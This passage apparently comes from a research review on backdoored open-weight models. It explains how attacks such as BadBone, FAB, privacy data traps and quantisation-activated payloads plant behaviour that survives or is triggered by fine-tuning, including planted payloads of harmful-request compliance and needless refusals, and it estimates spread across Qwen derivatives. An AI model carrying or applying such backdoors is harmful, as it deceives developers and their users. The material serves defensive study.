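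Before the developer's training, the strengthened 7B model also produced the payload on about 5% of ordinary inputs. A company that ran the downloaded model in a test environment and logged its commands might have seen an unexplained attempt to upload a file of secrets. The false triggers were gone after the developer's training, so testing could have revealed them only before then.

A backdoor can also have side effects when the developer uses the model for a task the attacker didn't expect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Ripple Effect*, using 4 older language models and 16 text datasets. In one experiment, they backdoored BERT to label film reviews as negative if they contained a politician's surname. They then trained a new classifier on top of it to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and films. The classifier labelled 99.88%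 of entries containing the surname as "animal", compared with about 6% of entries without it.

Other tasks gave similar results. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the new classifier marked most triggered sentences as unacceptable when the attacker's label had been "negative", and as acceptable when it had been "positive". On a task about gender, it marked most triggered texts as female with either label. The new classifier had not been trained on the vector that the trigger produces, so the class it assigned to that vector was more or less accidental, as with the labels in NeuBA.

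A developer who noticed that the classifier had labelled a politician as an animal would investigate. This is a risk for an attacker who wants to distort opinions about a well-known person or brand, because the trigger has to be a common name, and common names appear in test data. A rare trigger is much less risky because nobody will see the odd outputs. The experiment also somewhat exaggerates the effect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained only the new classifier and kept BERT itself fixed, so fine-tuning didn't weaken the backdoor, much as in the traffic-sign experiment of 2017. They also describe a way for an attacker to reduce these side effects.

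### A backdoor that no gradient step can remove

In theory, an attacker can do far better than any of these methods. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that anyone can turn any neural network into a "persistent" one, which gradient descent doesn't change at all, whatever loss the developer trains on and for however many steps. A backdoor in such a network therefore survives fine-tuning unchanged.

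A network with weights θ is persistent against a loss if the gradient of that loss at θ is zero. Each training step moves the weights by −η times the gradient, so the first step leaves them at θ, and so does every later step. The first-order formula is therefore exact in this case. This is the only result here that holds for any length of training.

The same property makes a persistent network nearly useless against a real developer, who fine-tunes a model in order to change it. The loss would stay constant throughout training, and the model would learn nothing about invoices or customer e-mails. Most developers would notice within minutes and suspect a bug.

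Ordinary training doesn't produce networks like this. A model's loss on new data almost always has a nonzero gradient, which is why fine-tuning works. Someone has to deliberately construct a network whose gradient is zero for every possible loss. A practical attacker would want a network whose backdoor stays fixed while everything else can learn. The theorem doesn't provide that, because its construction freezes the useful parts of the network along with the backdoor.

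## Can a backdoor make use of the fine-tuning itself?

Researchers have also built attacks that use the developer's fine-tuning instead of only having to survive it. In some, the released model behaves normally, even when a tester uses the right trigger, until a developer fine-tunes it. In others, the model memorises the developer's private training data during fine-tuning and later reveals it to the attacker.

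### A trigger that does nothing until someone adapts the model

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) attacked image-recognition models that developers adapt by visual prompt learning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less computation. The developer leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a border of coloured pixels, which software adds to every image before the model processes it. A fixed table then translates some of the model's original labels into the developer's. This lets a model trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object sort satellite photographs into ten kinds of land.

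The BadBone backdoor activates only when an image has both a learned border and the trigger, a small white square in the corner. The attacker imitates the developer by learning a border on similar data, then alters the model so that it gives images with both the border and the square the attacker's label. The attacker also trains the model on ordinary images to keep it accurate. The developer later learns a new border, and the backdoor works with that one too.

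The table gives the results for one of the three models, ResNet50, on three tasks with ten labels each.

| Developer's task | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Accuracy on ordinary images, clean model | Accuracy on ordinary images, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 12.4% | 98.7% | 51.6% | 91.0% |
| House numbers | 23.0% | 99.2% | 57.9% | 93.2% |
| Satellite photographs | 10.7% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 95.5% |

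The clean model's ASR is above zero, presumably because some of the images do belong to the attacker's class. The backdoored model is much better at the developer's task because the attacker had already trained it on similar images, so a developer who tried both would choose it. However, its accuracy on the original 1,000 labels fell from about 76% to 72%, which anyone could have noticed by comparing it with the published score.

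Yang and colleagues tested the trigger without a border by adding the white square to test images from the original 1,000-label task. The backdoored model and a clean model each gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of these images. About one image in a thousand belongs to that label, so a model unaffected by the trigger would give the label at about this rate.

The figures that Yang and colleagues report may contain a mistake. The clean and backdoored ResNet50 models both misclassified 24.16% of the triggered images, but the backdoored model misclassified about 28% of the same kind of images without the trigger, and a white square shouldn't make a model more accurate. The 0.10% and the 98.7% also come from different images and sets of labels, so they don't show how the square affects the developer's own images before there is a border.

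Yang and colleagues tested six published defences on the backdoored models, and most of the models evaded them. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* notes that a clean scan of the downloaded model applies only to the model before the backdoor becomes active.

The attacker needs a fairly good idea of the developer's task. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model on different everyday photographs from the developer's, the ASR was still 97.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images matched the clean model's. When they prepared it on photographs of faces labelled by gender and the developer's task was to classify animals and vehicles, the ASR was 79.3%, but accuracy was only 11.5%. That is close to guessing among ten labels, and no developer would deploy such a model. The 79.3% may not reflect a working backdoor, because a model that gave the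 attacker's label to most images, triggered or not, would produce similar figures.

In BadBone, the developer never updates the weights, so the backdoor can't erode, which is the main difficulty for other inherited backdoors. For the same reason, these results don't show that it would survive fine-tuning. According to Help Net Security, the attack also depends on the developer using the label table that the model's provider recommends, and researchers know of no case outside the laboratory.

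### Fine-tuning as the trigger

In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) did something similar with language models and ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, FAB, produces a model that behaves normally when released and starts to misbehave after a developer fine-tunes it on harmless data. In the main experiments, the fine-tuning acts as the trigger, and the payload then appears in response to ordinary requests that contain no secret pattern. By the usual definition these are not quite backdoors, although an earlier version of the paper was titled *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*.

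They tested three payloads: inserting the name of a fast-food brand into answers, complying with harmful requests, and refusing ordinary requests with a superficial excuse. The models had at most 3 billion parameters. The simulated developers trained them for 2,000 updates on general instructions, programming, mathematics or medical questions. The table gives the share of answers in which the payload appeared.

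| Model and payload | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, brand name, unaltered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-2, brand name, prepared | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmful requests, unaltered | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmful requests, prepared | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
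| Phi-2, needless refusals, unaltered | 2.6% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 6.3% | Not tested |
| Phi-2, needless refusals, prepared | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | Not tested |

The brand name almost never appeared after training on general instructions, because each example pairs an ordinary question with an ordinary answer and so directly teaches the model not to advertise. Training on programming or mathematics data teaches the model little about answering general questions, so it does not suppress the payload once it has appeared. Needless refusals are the hardest payload for the attacker to produce, since most fine-tuning data teaches a model to answer.

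### How an attacker can prepare a model to change for the worse

A language model has far more weights than it needs for any one behaviour, so many different settings of the weights give nearly the same answers. But these settings can respond differently to further training. Suppose a payload appears when a certain quantity in the model rises above 1, and fine-tuning usually raises that quantity by about 0.3. An honest release starts at 0.2 and an attacker's release starts at 0.9, so both are below 1 and behave alike before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the honest model is at 0.5, but the attacker's is at 1.2 and the payload appears.

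A little notation makes this more precise. Write θ for the released weights, ft(θ) for the weights after the developer's fine-tuning, and L_pay for the payload loss, which is the backdoor loss measured on ordinary inputs. In the attacks described earlier, the attacker lowers the backdoor loss at θ. The FAB attacker instead wants two things at once:

- after fine-tuning: L_pay(ft(θ)) is low
- before fine-tuning: the outputs at θ stay close to those of an honest model

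The attacker can't compute ft exactly, because it depends on the developer's data and settings. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore repeatedly simulated a short fine-tuning run on general-purpose data, measured the payload loss at the end, and adjusted the starting weights to lower that loss. This is an extreme form of the gradient compatibility that PersistBD relies on, since clean updates bring out a payload that was absent before.

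The researchers also trained the model to show the payload when they disturbed its weights at random. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, training with random disturbance alone gave a success rate of 0.2% after fine-tuning. Imitated fine-tuning alone gave 6.5% to 14.8%, depending on the developer's data, and the two together gave 12.1% to 40.1%. One can picture the released model as sitting in a small region of weights that produce normal behaviour, with the payload nearby in many directions, especially those that fine-tuning tends to take.

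An attacker can do worse by guessing the developer's data correctly. When Gloaguen and colleagues built FAB by imitating fine-tuning on programming data and the developer also used programming data, the payload appeared in only 0.5% of answers. Imitating fine-tuning on general data worked far better for every kind of developer they tried. A close match did help BadBone and the strengthened backdoors. Li, Wang and colleagues, who introduce another fine-tuning-activated attack called Dormant Backdoor, object that recent attacks of this kind assume access to the distribution of the developer's data, which is rarely realistic. FAB doesn't seem to need that access.

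### How often it would work, and what a test before fine-tuning is worth

Gloaguen and colleagues describe FAB as robust to the developer's choices, which seems overstated. They varied the developer's settings one at a time for the brand-name payload on the 1-billion-parameter model and did five runs for each setting.

| Developer's choice | Payload after medical questions | Payload after programming | Payload after mathematics |
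|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many updates | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimiser | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The payload also stayed below 5% at each of three other learning rates, two lower than usual and one higher. So the attack works well mainly against developers who stay close to common default settings, as many do.

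The preparation also made the models somewhat less capable. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model that would later comply with harmful requests scored 42.7% on a programming benchmark, compared with 56.7% for the original model. On school mathematics, it scored 56.4%, compared with 68.5% for the original. Nobody has reported whether the method works on models larger than 3 billion parameters, partly because repeatedly imitating fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power.

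A safety test on the downloaded model is therefore weak evidence of how safe the derivative is. In the harmful-request experiment, the prepared Llama model complied slightly less often than the original before fine-tuning, so someone choosing on safety alone would have picked the prepared one. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing again after fine-tuning. The payload emerged after a few hundred updates, so a short trial run would often reveal it. The researchers also suggest that compressing the model or adding random noise to its weights may make the payload appear with less computation.

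Retesting after fine-tuning would catch a brand name that appears in half of all answers, but it might not show whether an increased willingness to answer harmful requests was planted. Fine-tuning also made the unaltered Llama model more willing to answer such requests. With programming data, the rate rose from 4.4% to 42.7%, so a developer who saw 90% might attribute it to the same side effect. Gloaguen and colleagues also describe a version in which the brand name appears only when the prompt contains a certain keyword. This is a true backdoor, dormant at release and hidden after fine-tuning unless the keyword is present, so retesting with ordinary prompts would miss it.

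### A base model that stores its developer's data

An attacker may be more interested in the data used to fine-tune a derivative than in what the derivative does. Suppose the company in the e-mail example fine-tunes on thousands of real customer letters. These may contain names, complaints and account details, and the company does not intend to publish them.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can alter a base model so that fine-tuning writes some of the training examples into its weights. Their "data traps" rely on a simple property of gradients. Consider one artificial neuron whose output is

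- h = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a single number. Suppose a training example x makes h positive, and let g be the rate at which the training loss rises with h. One step with learning rate η then changes w by −ηg·x and b by −ηg. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, the training example itself. If x is (0.2, 0.8) and ηg is 5, w changes by (−1, −4) and b by −5, and the division returns (0.2, 0.8). The attacker knows the old values of w and b, having set them, and reads the new ones from the derivative.

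Later training examples would ordinarily overwrite this record, so Feng and Tramèr designed each trap to work only once. The update that stores the example also pushes the neuron's output to zero for every later input. A neuron whose output stays at zero receives no further updates, so the stored example stays in the weights until training ends.

Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable grey pictures from an image model and nearly perfect sentences from BERT. They recovered dozens of examples in all, a small part of a typical training set. Some traps fail to close and can then wreck the model, so the published results come from runs in which the derivative remained usable. The attacker also has to see the derivative's weights, which is easy if the developer uploads the derivative to a model hub but not if the developer only offers it as an online service. Feng and Tramèr did recover training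 images with access only to a model's outputs, though from a small, simple network. They did not test LoRA, which would probably leave this kind of trap with no weights it could write to.

An attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model and see its outputs can still carry out a narrower attack, which tests whether a particular example was in the fine-tuning data. Feng and Tramèr prepared models that let an attacker determine this with certainty for one chosen example. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, developed a more widely applicable version that makes guesses about whether an example was included more accurate. In both attacks, the attacker must already have a candidate example.

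### Extracting fine-tuning data by asking for it

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits. Its attacker only sends requests to the deployed fine-tune and doesn't need its weights or a candidate example.

Fine-tuning data for a chatbot usually pairs user queries with the desired answers. Before release, the attacker trains the model on their own queries so that a secret instruction makes it repeat a query from its training data that starts with a word the attacker names. After a developer fine-tunes the model on private data, the same instruction makes it repeat the developer's queries. The payload therefore depends on the data the model was most recently trained on.

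Zhang, Sun and colleagues prepared four models and fine-tuned each on 5,000 general instruction examples. The attacker's data contained none of the queries in those examples. To score an output, they found the real query that shared the longest opening with it, then divided twice the length of that opening by the combined length of the two texts. For example, if both texts are 20 tokens long and their first 10 tokens agree, the match is 50%. The comparison models had no backdoor but received the same fine-tuning and the same instruction.

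| Base model | Average match, no backdoor | Average match, backdoor | Best match in ten tries, no backdoor | Best match in ten tries, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 11.6% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.4% | 29.8% | 27.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.4% | 43.3% | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.7% | 49.2% | 33.0% | 81.3% |

Within each family, the larger model leaked more. The backdoor lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by no more than about half a point, so a benchmark comparison wouldn't expose it.

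In that test, the attacker knew which words the real queries began with. In a more realistic test, the attacker had to guess, and tried the most common first words from public collections of instructions. Up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries appeared word for word in the model's outputs. When the attacker knew all the first words and made a great many attempts, the figure for Qwen2.5-32B rose to 94.9%.

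These rates measure the share of real queries the attacker recovered, not the share of outputs that were real. In the realistic test, the attacker tried between 50 and 300 first words and collected 2,000 outputs for each one that looked genuine, so the extraction could easily take 100,000 outputs. In the ideal test, the attacker collected 200 outputs per query, a million in total. The attacker then has to separate the real queries from the invented ones, though it helps that real ones tend to recur. A company that limits requests or looks at what its users send would have a fair chance of noticing the extraction.

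### The setting that makes the theft possible

Why does a model remember the queries at all? A developer wants the model to learn the answers, but training software can compute the loss on the whole example or on the answer alone:

- loss on everything: L = L_query + L_answer
- loss on the answer only: L = L_answer

With the first setting, the model also learns to predict what users write, and over several passes through the data it memorises many of the queries. These are hard to extract in normal use because a chat product only lets the model write as the assistant. The backdoor lets the attacker extract them by making the model write as if it were the user.

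Zhang, Sun and colleagues write that several open-source training frameworks compute loss on the queries by default, including version 0.15.1 of Hugging Face's TRL library, which they used. When they changed this setting for Qwen2.5-7B, extraction became much less successful.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Average match | Best match in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor, loss on queries | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| Backdoor, loss on queries | 29.8% | 63.5% |
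| Backdoor, loss on answers only | 5.2% | 14.3% |

By this measure, a developer with a compromised base model and the safer setting leaks less than one with an honest base model and the default. The evidence comes from one model and one data set, but the effect should hold more widely because the reason for it is clear. The setting protects only the queries. The model still has to learn the answers, so a firm whose secrets are in the answers can't rely on it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues concentrated on queries and name the extraction of answers as future work.

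Other choices by the developer helped much less. With a LoRA adapter, the average match for Qwen2.5-7B was 30.6%, about the same as with full fine-tuning. Longer training made the theft easier, and in one run the average match rose from 10.5% after one pass through the data to 62.9% after ten. The ordinary backdoor in the coding agents, by contrast, faded with more clean training. Differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on the weights and adds noise to the updates, cut the average match on a set of mathematics problems from 50.9% to about 1%. But it also cut the derivative's accuracy on such problems from 14.0% to less than 5%.

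How well the attack carries over to specialised data is less certain. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested two models on both a finance data set and a mathematics data set, and each model's figures for the two are identical, presumably because one set was copied by mistake. The 50.9% in the privacy experiment is separate evidence that the attack works on mathematics.

Malicious code shipped with the weights can also steal training data. Feng and Tramèr cite work from 2017 in which an attacker tampered with the training code so that the finished model leaked its training data. If such code runs on the developer's own computer with internet access, it could send the files away directly, without the model memorising anything. Computing the loss on answers alone would not stop that. The developer can read the code, refuse to run it or cut off its network access, but none of these helps against a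 backdoor in the weights.

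## How far could one backdoored base model spread?

The experiments described so far followed a backdoor from one base model into one derivative at a time. A popular base model has thousands of derivatives, and the harm a backdoor could do depends on how many of them still respond to the trigger and how many people use them. Hugging Face counts the derivatives fairly well but measures their use only roughly. Nobody has measured how many derivatives of a compromised model would keep its backdoor.

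### How many models share a base

Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the largest family of open-weight models. In an August 2026 report quoted by the technology research firm Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. In the first seven months of 2026, developers uploaded roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

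Other counts differ widely. Hugging Face (2026) gave two figures in March. Fortune (2026) reports that in August Alibaba claimed about twice as many derivatives as Hugging Face had counted. The newest figure comes from Hugging Face's autumn report, which 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) summarises in Chinese.

| Date | Who counted | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Hugging Face, models built on Qwen | Over 113,000 |
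| March 2026 | Hugging Face, every model tagged "Qwen" | Over 200,000 |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face, in Constellation Research | 151,448 |
| August 2026 | Alibaba, in Fortune | Over 300,000 |
| November 2026 | Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 | Over 170,000 |

Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a derivative. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* notes that Alibaba's figure can include compressed versions and combinations of several models as well as fine-tunes. In March, the total for all tagged models was about 1.8 times the total for only those built on Qwen. Applying the same ratio to August's 151,448 gives about 268,000, not far from Alibaba's claim. Alibaba may also count models on other sites.

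None of these totals counts the derivatives of a single base model. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so 151,448 derivatives is an average of about 330 per release. The distribution is surely very uneven, and a few releases probably have thousands of derivatives while many have almost none. An attacker who compromised one release would reach only its descendants. Reaching the whole family would require something further upstream, such as an insider with access to every training run or poisoned data that Alibaba used repeatedly.

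The most popular base model also changes over time. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks downloads and derivatives of open models, found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and later led by more than 400 million. A backdoor planted in the leading American model of 2023 would have reached many developers that year but would reach fewer today.

A developer may not realise which family a model belongs to. Most open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese account of the August report. Some were fine-tunes, while others were compressed, converted to another file format or adjusted for particular hardware. A company that chose an American publisher to avoid Chinese weights could easily have ended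 up with them anyway.

### Who makes the copies

The third-largest source of derivatives, after Alibaba and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in versions that are compressed or easier to fine-tune. Many developers start from Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model rather than Alibaba's original.

Most compressed copies come from third parties like this. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 Qwen conversions in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. 华尔街见闻 reports that people download these copies about 39.6 million times a month. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compares 87 compressed versions of one popular release, Qwen3.6-27B, from seven uploaders, none of them Alibaba.

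These intermediaries would pass on a backdoor in the original model to people who never visit the publisher's page. Even if the original is clean, anyone who takes over a popular intermediary's account could plant a backdoor that reaches everyone downstream of that account, without touching Alibaba's own files. This risk comes from the intermediary's position in the chain, so it exists even if the account's owners are honest.

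Derivatives can also have derivatives. Someone might fine-tune Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, another person might merge the result with a second model, and a third might compress the merge. Suppose each round of fine-tuning leaves the backdoor working in half of the resulting models, and copying and compressing never remove it. After two rounds of fine-tuning, a quarter of the models would still have the backdoor, and after four rounds about 6% would. A longer chain would therefore make the backdoor less likely to survive only if the added steps include fine-tuning.

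### How much of this anyone uses

Most models on the hub are rarely downloaded. According to The AI Wire's summary of the August report, 85.6% of the 2.96 million public model repositories had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is still about 44,000 repositories. In March, Hugging Face reported that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. It also reported that about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads, far below August's 85.6%, so the two reports presumably counted differently.

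The most downloaded models also tend to be small and old. According to 华尔街见闻, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads among models of known size, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. None of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022. The best known, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into lists of numbers for search engines. Programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months.

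Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, though. Diario TI explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one person or automated test that fetches a model every night can produce hundreds of downloads. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds only one. A count of three downloads is reasonable evidence that nobody uses a model, but download figures are much weaker evidence of which popular models handle important work.

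An attacker might reach far more software by planting a backdoor in a small model from 2022 than in one of the large new chat models that attract the most attention. The small model's owner can still upload a changed version, and some programs download whatever version is current. But a backdoor in a model like all-MiniLM-L6-v2 could only distort search results or classifications. It couldn't make an agent run a command, because the model doesn't generate text.

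### A commercial product on someone else's base

The hub's figures leave out companies that fine-tune an open-weight model without publishing the result. One of them is Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One such product can have more users than thousands of hobbyists' uploads combined. None of the works discussed here suggests that Kimi K2.5 is backdoored.

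Composer 2 also lengthens the chain of trust. Suppose a bank's programmers use a coding agent built on an open-weight model. The bank has a contract with the agent's maker and can ask it questions. The maker's only contract with the base model's publisher may be a licence that lets anyone use the model, and the maker may know little about how the publisher trained it. The bank therefore depends on the honesty and competence of a publisher it may never have heard of.

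This arrangement is common. Hugging Face writes that startups frequently use open models as default components, and gives the example of Tinker, a Thinking Machines product that offers only open-weight models. More than 30% of Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts on Hugging Face. This suggests that large firms take part as well as hobbyists, though a company with an account may not have deployed anything.

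To make Composer 2, Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 before fine-tuning it, which may weaken a backdoor more than fine-tuning alone does. The most valuable commercial derivatives may therefore be among the least likely to inherit a backdoor, because their makers can afford the most thorough retraining.

### How adapters and merges pass a backdoor on

A LoRA adapter does not alter a backdoor in the base model's weights, and the backdoor still worked every time in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents. Anyone who downloads an adapter also needs the base model it was trained for, or a close relative, so a popular adapter brings more people to the same base.

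The backdoor can also come from the adapter. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a backdoored adapter once and then combined it with several adapters that improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Combining adapters only requires adding their weights, with no further training. The combined adapters kept both the backdoor and their usefulness on those tasks. An attacker could use this method to publish many attractive backdoored adapters with little extra work, while the base model stayed clean.

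Merging combines the weights of several models into one, usually so that the result has the skills of all of them. People who merge models generally start with fine-tunes of the same base. Write θ_0 for the base model's weights, θ_1 to θ_n for the fine-tunes, and λ_i for the share of each fine-tune's changes that goes into the merge. A common recipe is

- merged weights = θ_0 + λ_1(θ_1 − θ_0) + … + λ_n(θ_n − θ_0)

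If every share is 1/n, this is the plain average of the fine-tunes.

The formula shows why it matters where the attacker planted the backdoor. If it is in one of the fine-tunes, merging shrinks it along with that model's other changes. With five models and equal shares, only a fifth of the planted change remains. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *BadMerging* that existing backdoors in image models mostly failed for this reason. They then designed one that stays effective when scaled down, and showed that an attacker who contributes a single model can compromise the merged model.

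A backdoor in the shared base is in θ_0, which the formula includes at full strength. Only the fine-tunes' changes can weaken it, and merging shrinks those changes too. As a simplified example, suppose a backdoor works as long as one particular weight is above 0.7. The base has it at 1.0, and three developers' fine-tuning moves it to 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The first developer has unknowingly removed the backdoor, but the three values average 0.8, so the merged model has it again.

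Real backdoors involve many weights, and if all three developers had pushed the weight below 0.7, it would have stayed below 0.7 after merging. The works discussed here don't test whether merging restores a faded backdoor. Still, the formula suggests that someone who merges fine-tunes shouldn't assume that one carefully trained model will remove a backdoor carried by the others.

### Compressed copies and distillation

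Compression usually means quantisation, in which the uploader rounds each weight to one of a small set of values so that the model takes up less memory. The aim is to change its behaviour as little as possible. oobabooga ranked 87 versions of Qwen3.6-27B by how far their predictions differed from the original's on about 250,000 tokens of ordinary text. A version that closely matches the original will probably reproduce any backdoor too, but the ranking doesn't show this directly, because the text presumably contained no trigger.

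Quantisation therefore isn't much of a defence, and an attacker can also exploit it. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved once quantised, for example by writing insecure code or inserting advertising. Quantisation rounds a model's weights, so many different full-precision models become the same quantised model. If weights are rounded to the nearest half, 0.31 and 0.44 both become 0.5. The attacker can then search for a full-precision model that behaves well but rounds to one that misbehaves.

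*Mind the Gap* (2025), a later paper by Egashira and colleagues, extended the attack to GGUF, the format of those 28,531 Qwen conversions. For insecure code, it reported a gap of 88.7 percentage points between the full-size and compressed models. These payloads need no secret trigger because compression activates them, much as fine-tuning does in the attacks on the developer's own training. An uploader who compresses such a model in good faith would activate the payload, and a safety test on the full-size release would not reveal it.

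Distillation works differently because no weights pass from one model to the other. A developer trains one model, the student, on a large number of answers produced by another, the teacher, so a planted behaviour could reach the student only through those answers. If none of the prompts contain the trigger, the teacher never produces the payload, and the student has nothing obvious to copy.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that this reasoning can fail. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a copy of the original model on the rest, which contained no mention of animals. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

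The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited mathematical version of this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough step towards the teacher's answers, on any subject, moves the student towards the teacher in general. Models with different starting weights encode information differently, so an adjustment that makes one resemble the teacher on numbers wouldn't be expected to make it favour owls.

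This is at best suggestive evidence about backdoors. The owl preference had no trigger and appeared in ordinary answers, so Cloud and colleagues' result doesn't establish how well a hidden conditional rule would pass through unrelated data. Subliminal transfer would matter most in a fairly narrow case, when somebody distils from an altered copy of a model into the genuine one. A student built on the compromised base already has the backdoor in its weights before distillation fine-tunes it, and a student with an unrelated base would probably pick up little.

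### The leverage argument

These routes support an argument for treating a popular base model as an unusually valuable target. Its premises are:

1. The attacker has to plant the backdoor only once.
2. Many developers build on the same base model.
3. Their products fail together, because the same trigger works in many of them.
4. No single developer is likely to look for the backdoor.

If all four hold, the attacker gains far more than by putting the same effort into compromising one company's product, and the people at risk do less to prevent the attack than they would if they acted together.

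The evidence for the first premise is good. Researchers have planted backdoors for less than $100, although making one survive later training takes more skill, and the one large coding model in that research became much worse at coding. The derivative counts support the second premise, though one release has far fewer derivatives than a whole family. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* adds a reason to expect concentration to continue, since more developers create more derivatives, which attract more developers.

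The third premise, shared failure, concerns how harm is distributed as well as its average amount. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of running a backdoored model. If they use unrelated models and the risks are independent, about ten will be affected, and the chance of more than 50 is practically zero. If they all use the same base model and every derivative would inherit any backdoor in it, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. Insurers and regulators worry far more about the second case, because companies that all fail at once can't help each other.

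Fine-tuning makes the failure less uniform than this, because the same backdoor may remain strong in one derivative and disappear in another. In older attacks on text classifiers, the trigger could also produce different labels in different products. So the third premise holds only partly for language models, and to what extent is an open question.

The fourth premise is that individual developers have little incentive to check a base model for backdoors. Suppose, for illustration, that a popular base has a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor, that a developer's derivative has a 10% chance of keeping it, and that an attack would cost the developer $1 million. The developer's expected loss is then $100, even if the attacker can reach its product. Few developers would spend thousands of dollars investigating the model to avoid that loss. If 1,000 developers with exposed products share the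 base, their combined expected loss is $100,000. They could benefit from sharing the cost of a $20,000 investigation if it had a good chance of finding the backdoor, although each would still prefer that the others paid.

Some derivatives may also get little human attention. According to 凤凰网, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the hub in September 2026. An agent could run more checks than a hurried person would, but only if someone had asked it to.

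### An illustration with made-up rates

The number of exposed systems can be written as a product:

- exposed systems = N × k × e

Nobody knows what share of derivatives keep a working backdoor, or what share of those are deployed where an attacker's text can reach them. If the first share were 10% and the second 1%, about 15,100 of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives would keep the backdoor, and about 151 systems would be exposed.

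This is an illustration of how the parts combine, and the result changes enormously with the guesses.

| Derivatives included | Keep a working backdoor (k) | Within an attacker's reach (e) | Exposed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 151,448 | 10% | 1% | 151 |
| All 151,448 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 or 2 |
| All 151,448 | 50% | 5% | About 3,790 |
| About 21,800 with at least 200 downloads | 10% | 1% | 22 |
| About 2,270 in the most downloaded 1.5% | 10% | 30% | 68 |
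| About 330, the average for one Qwen release | 10% | 1% | Fewer than 1 |

The fourth and fifth rows are based on the guess that Qwen derivatives have the same spread of downloads as the whole hub. The fifth is also based on the guess that people are much more likely to deploy a popular derivative than an obscure one. If both guesses are right, ignoring 98.5% of the derivatives only reduces the total from 151 to 68. The most important correction is in the last row, where the expected number of exposed public derivatives for an ordinary release is below one. The leverage argument therefore depends on the attacker compromising either a very popular release or something that many releases share.

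An attack success rate (ASR) from the fine-tuning experiments can't be used as k, the share of models in which the backdoor still works at all. The ASR measures how often the backdoor works in a single model. If the ASR is 20% after fine-tuning, every derivative might keep the backdoor and respond to a fifth of triggers, or a fifth of derivatives might respond every time while the others never do.

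Both numbers affect how many systems produce the payload when the attacker acts. If the 151 exposed systems each have a 20% ASR and read the trigger once, about 30 will produce it. If each reads the trigger ten times, with independent chances, about 135 will. To measure k, many developers would have to fine-tune the same compromised model for their own purposes, and a researcher would have to test every result. The studies so far have covered a few models and a few kinds of later training.

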